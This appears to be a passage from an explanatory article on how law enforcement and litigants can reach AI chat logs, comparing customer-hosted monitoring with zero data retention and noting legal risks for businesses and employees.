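Investigators who want the content of queries can go to the customer. Anthropic already asks government agencies to do this where possible, and it is practical when customers host their own logs. A law firm that receives an order directly can hire counsel, argue that the order is too broad and withhold privileged material. Anthropic would struggle to do this for the firm, because it does not know which chats concern which client.

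If the customer is the suspect, police will not want to order them to hand over the log, because they may delete it. Police could instead serve a warrant on the cloud company that stores the log and forbid it to tell the customer. If the customer controls the encryption key, the company may be able to supply only encrypted files.

Hosting its own log can expose a business to more legal risk than having no log. Suppose a manufacturer's engineers ask Claude about a brake fault, and injured drivers later sue. Under ZDR, there may be no record of those prompts outside the engineers' own files. With customer-hosted monitoring, the manufacturer has a searchable archive of them, which the drivers' lawyers can demand. The manufacturer can choose a short retention period in advance, but once it expects a lawsuit it must stop deleting anything relevant.

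The log also lets an employer see what its staff ask. An engineer who asked Claude about a lawyer for whistleblowers might have more to fear from the manufacturer's security team than from Anthropic's reviewers. If the monitoring software flags violent messages from an employee, the alert goes to the employer. The employer then has to decide whether to call the police, and it probably has less experience of such cases than OpenAI.

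Neither arrangement fully protects a customer from an order that covers future queries. The order in the New York Times lawsuit made OpenAI start keeping chats that it would otherwise have deleted. In a criminal case, an American judge can authorise a wiretap and order a communications company to help carry it out. Nobody has established how far that power extends to AI providers, but an order to copy one account's future prompts would be technically easy to obey.
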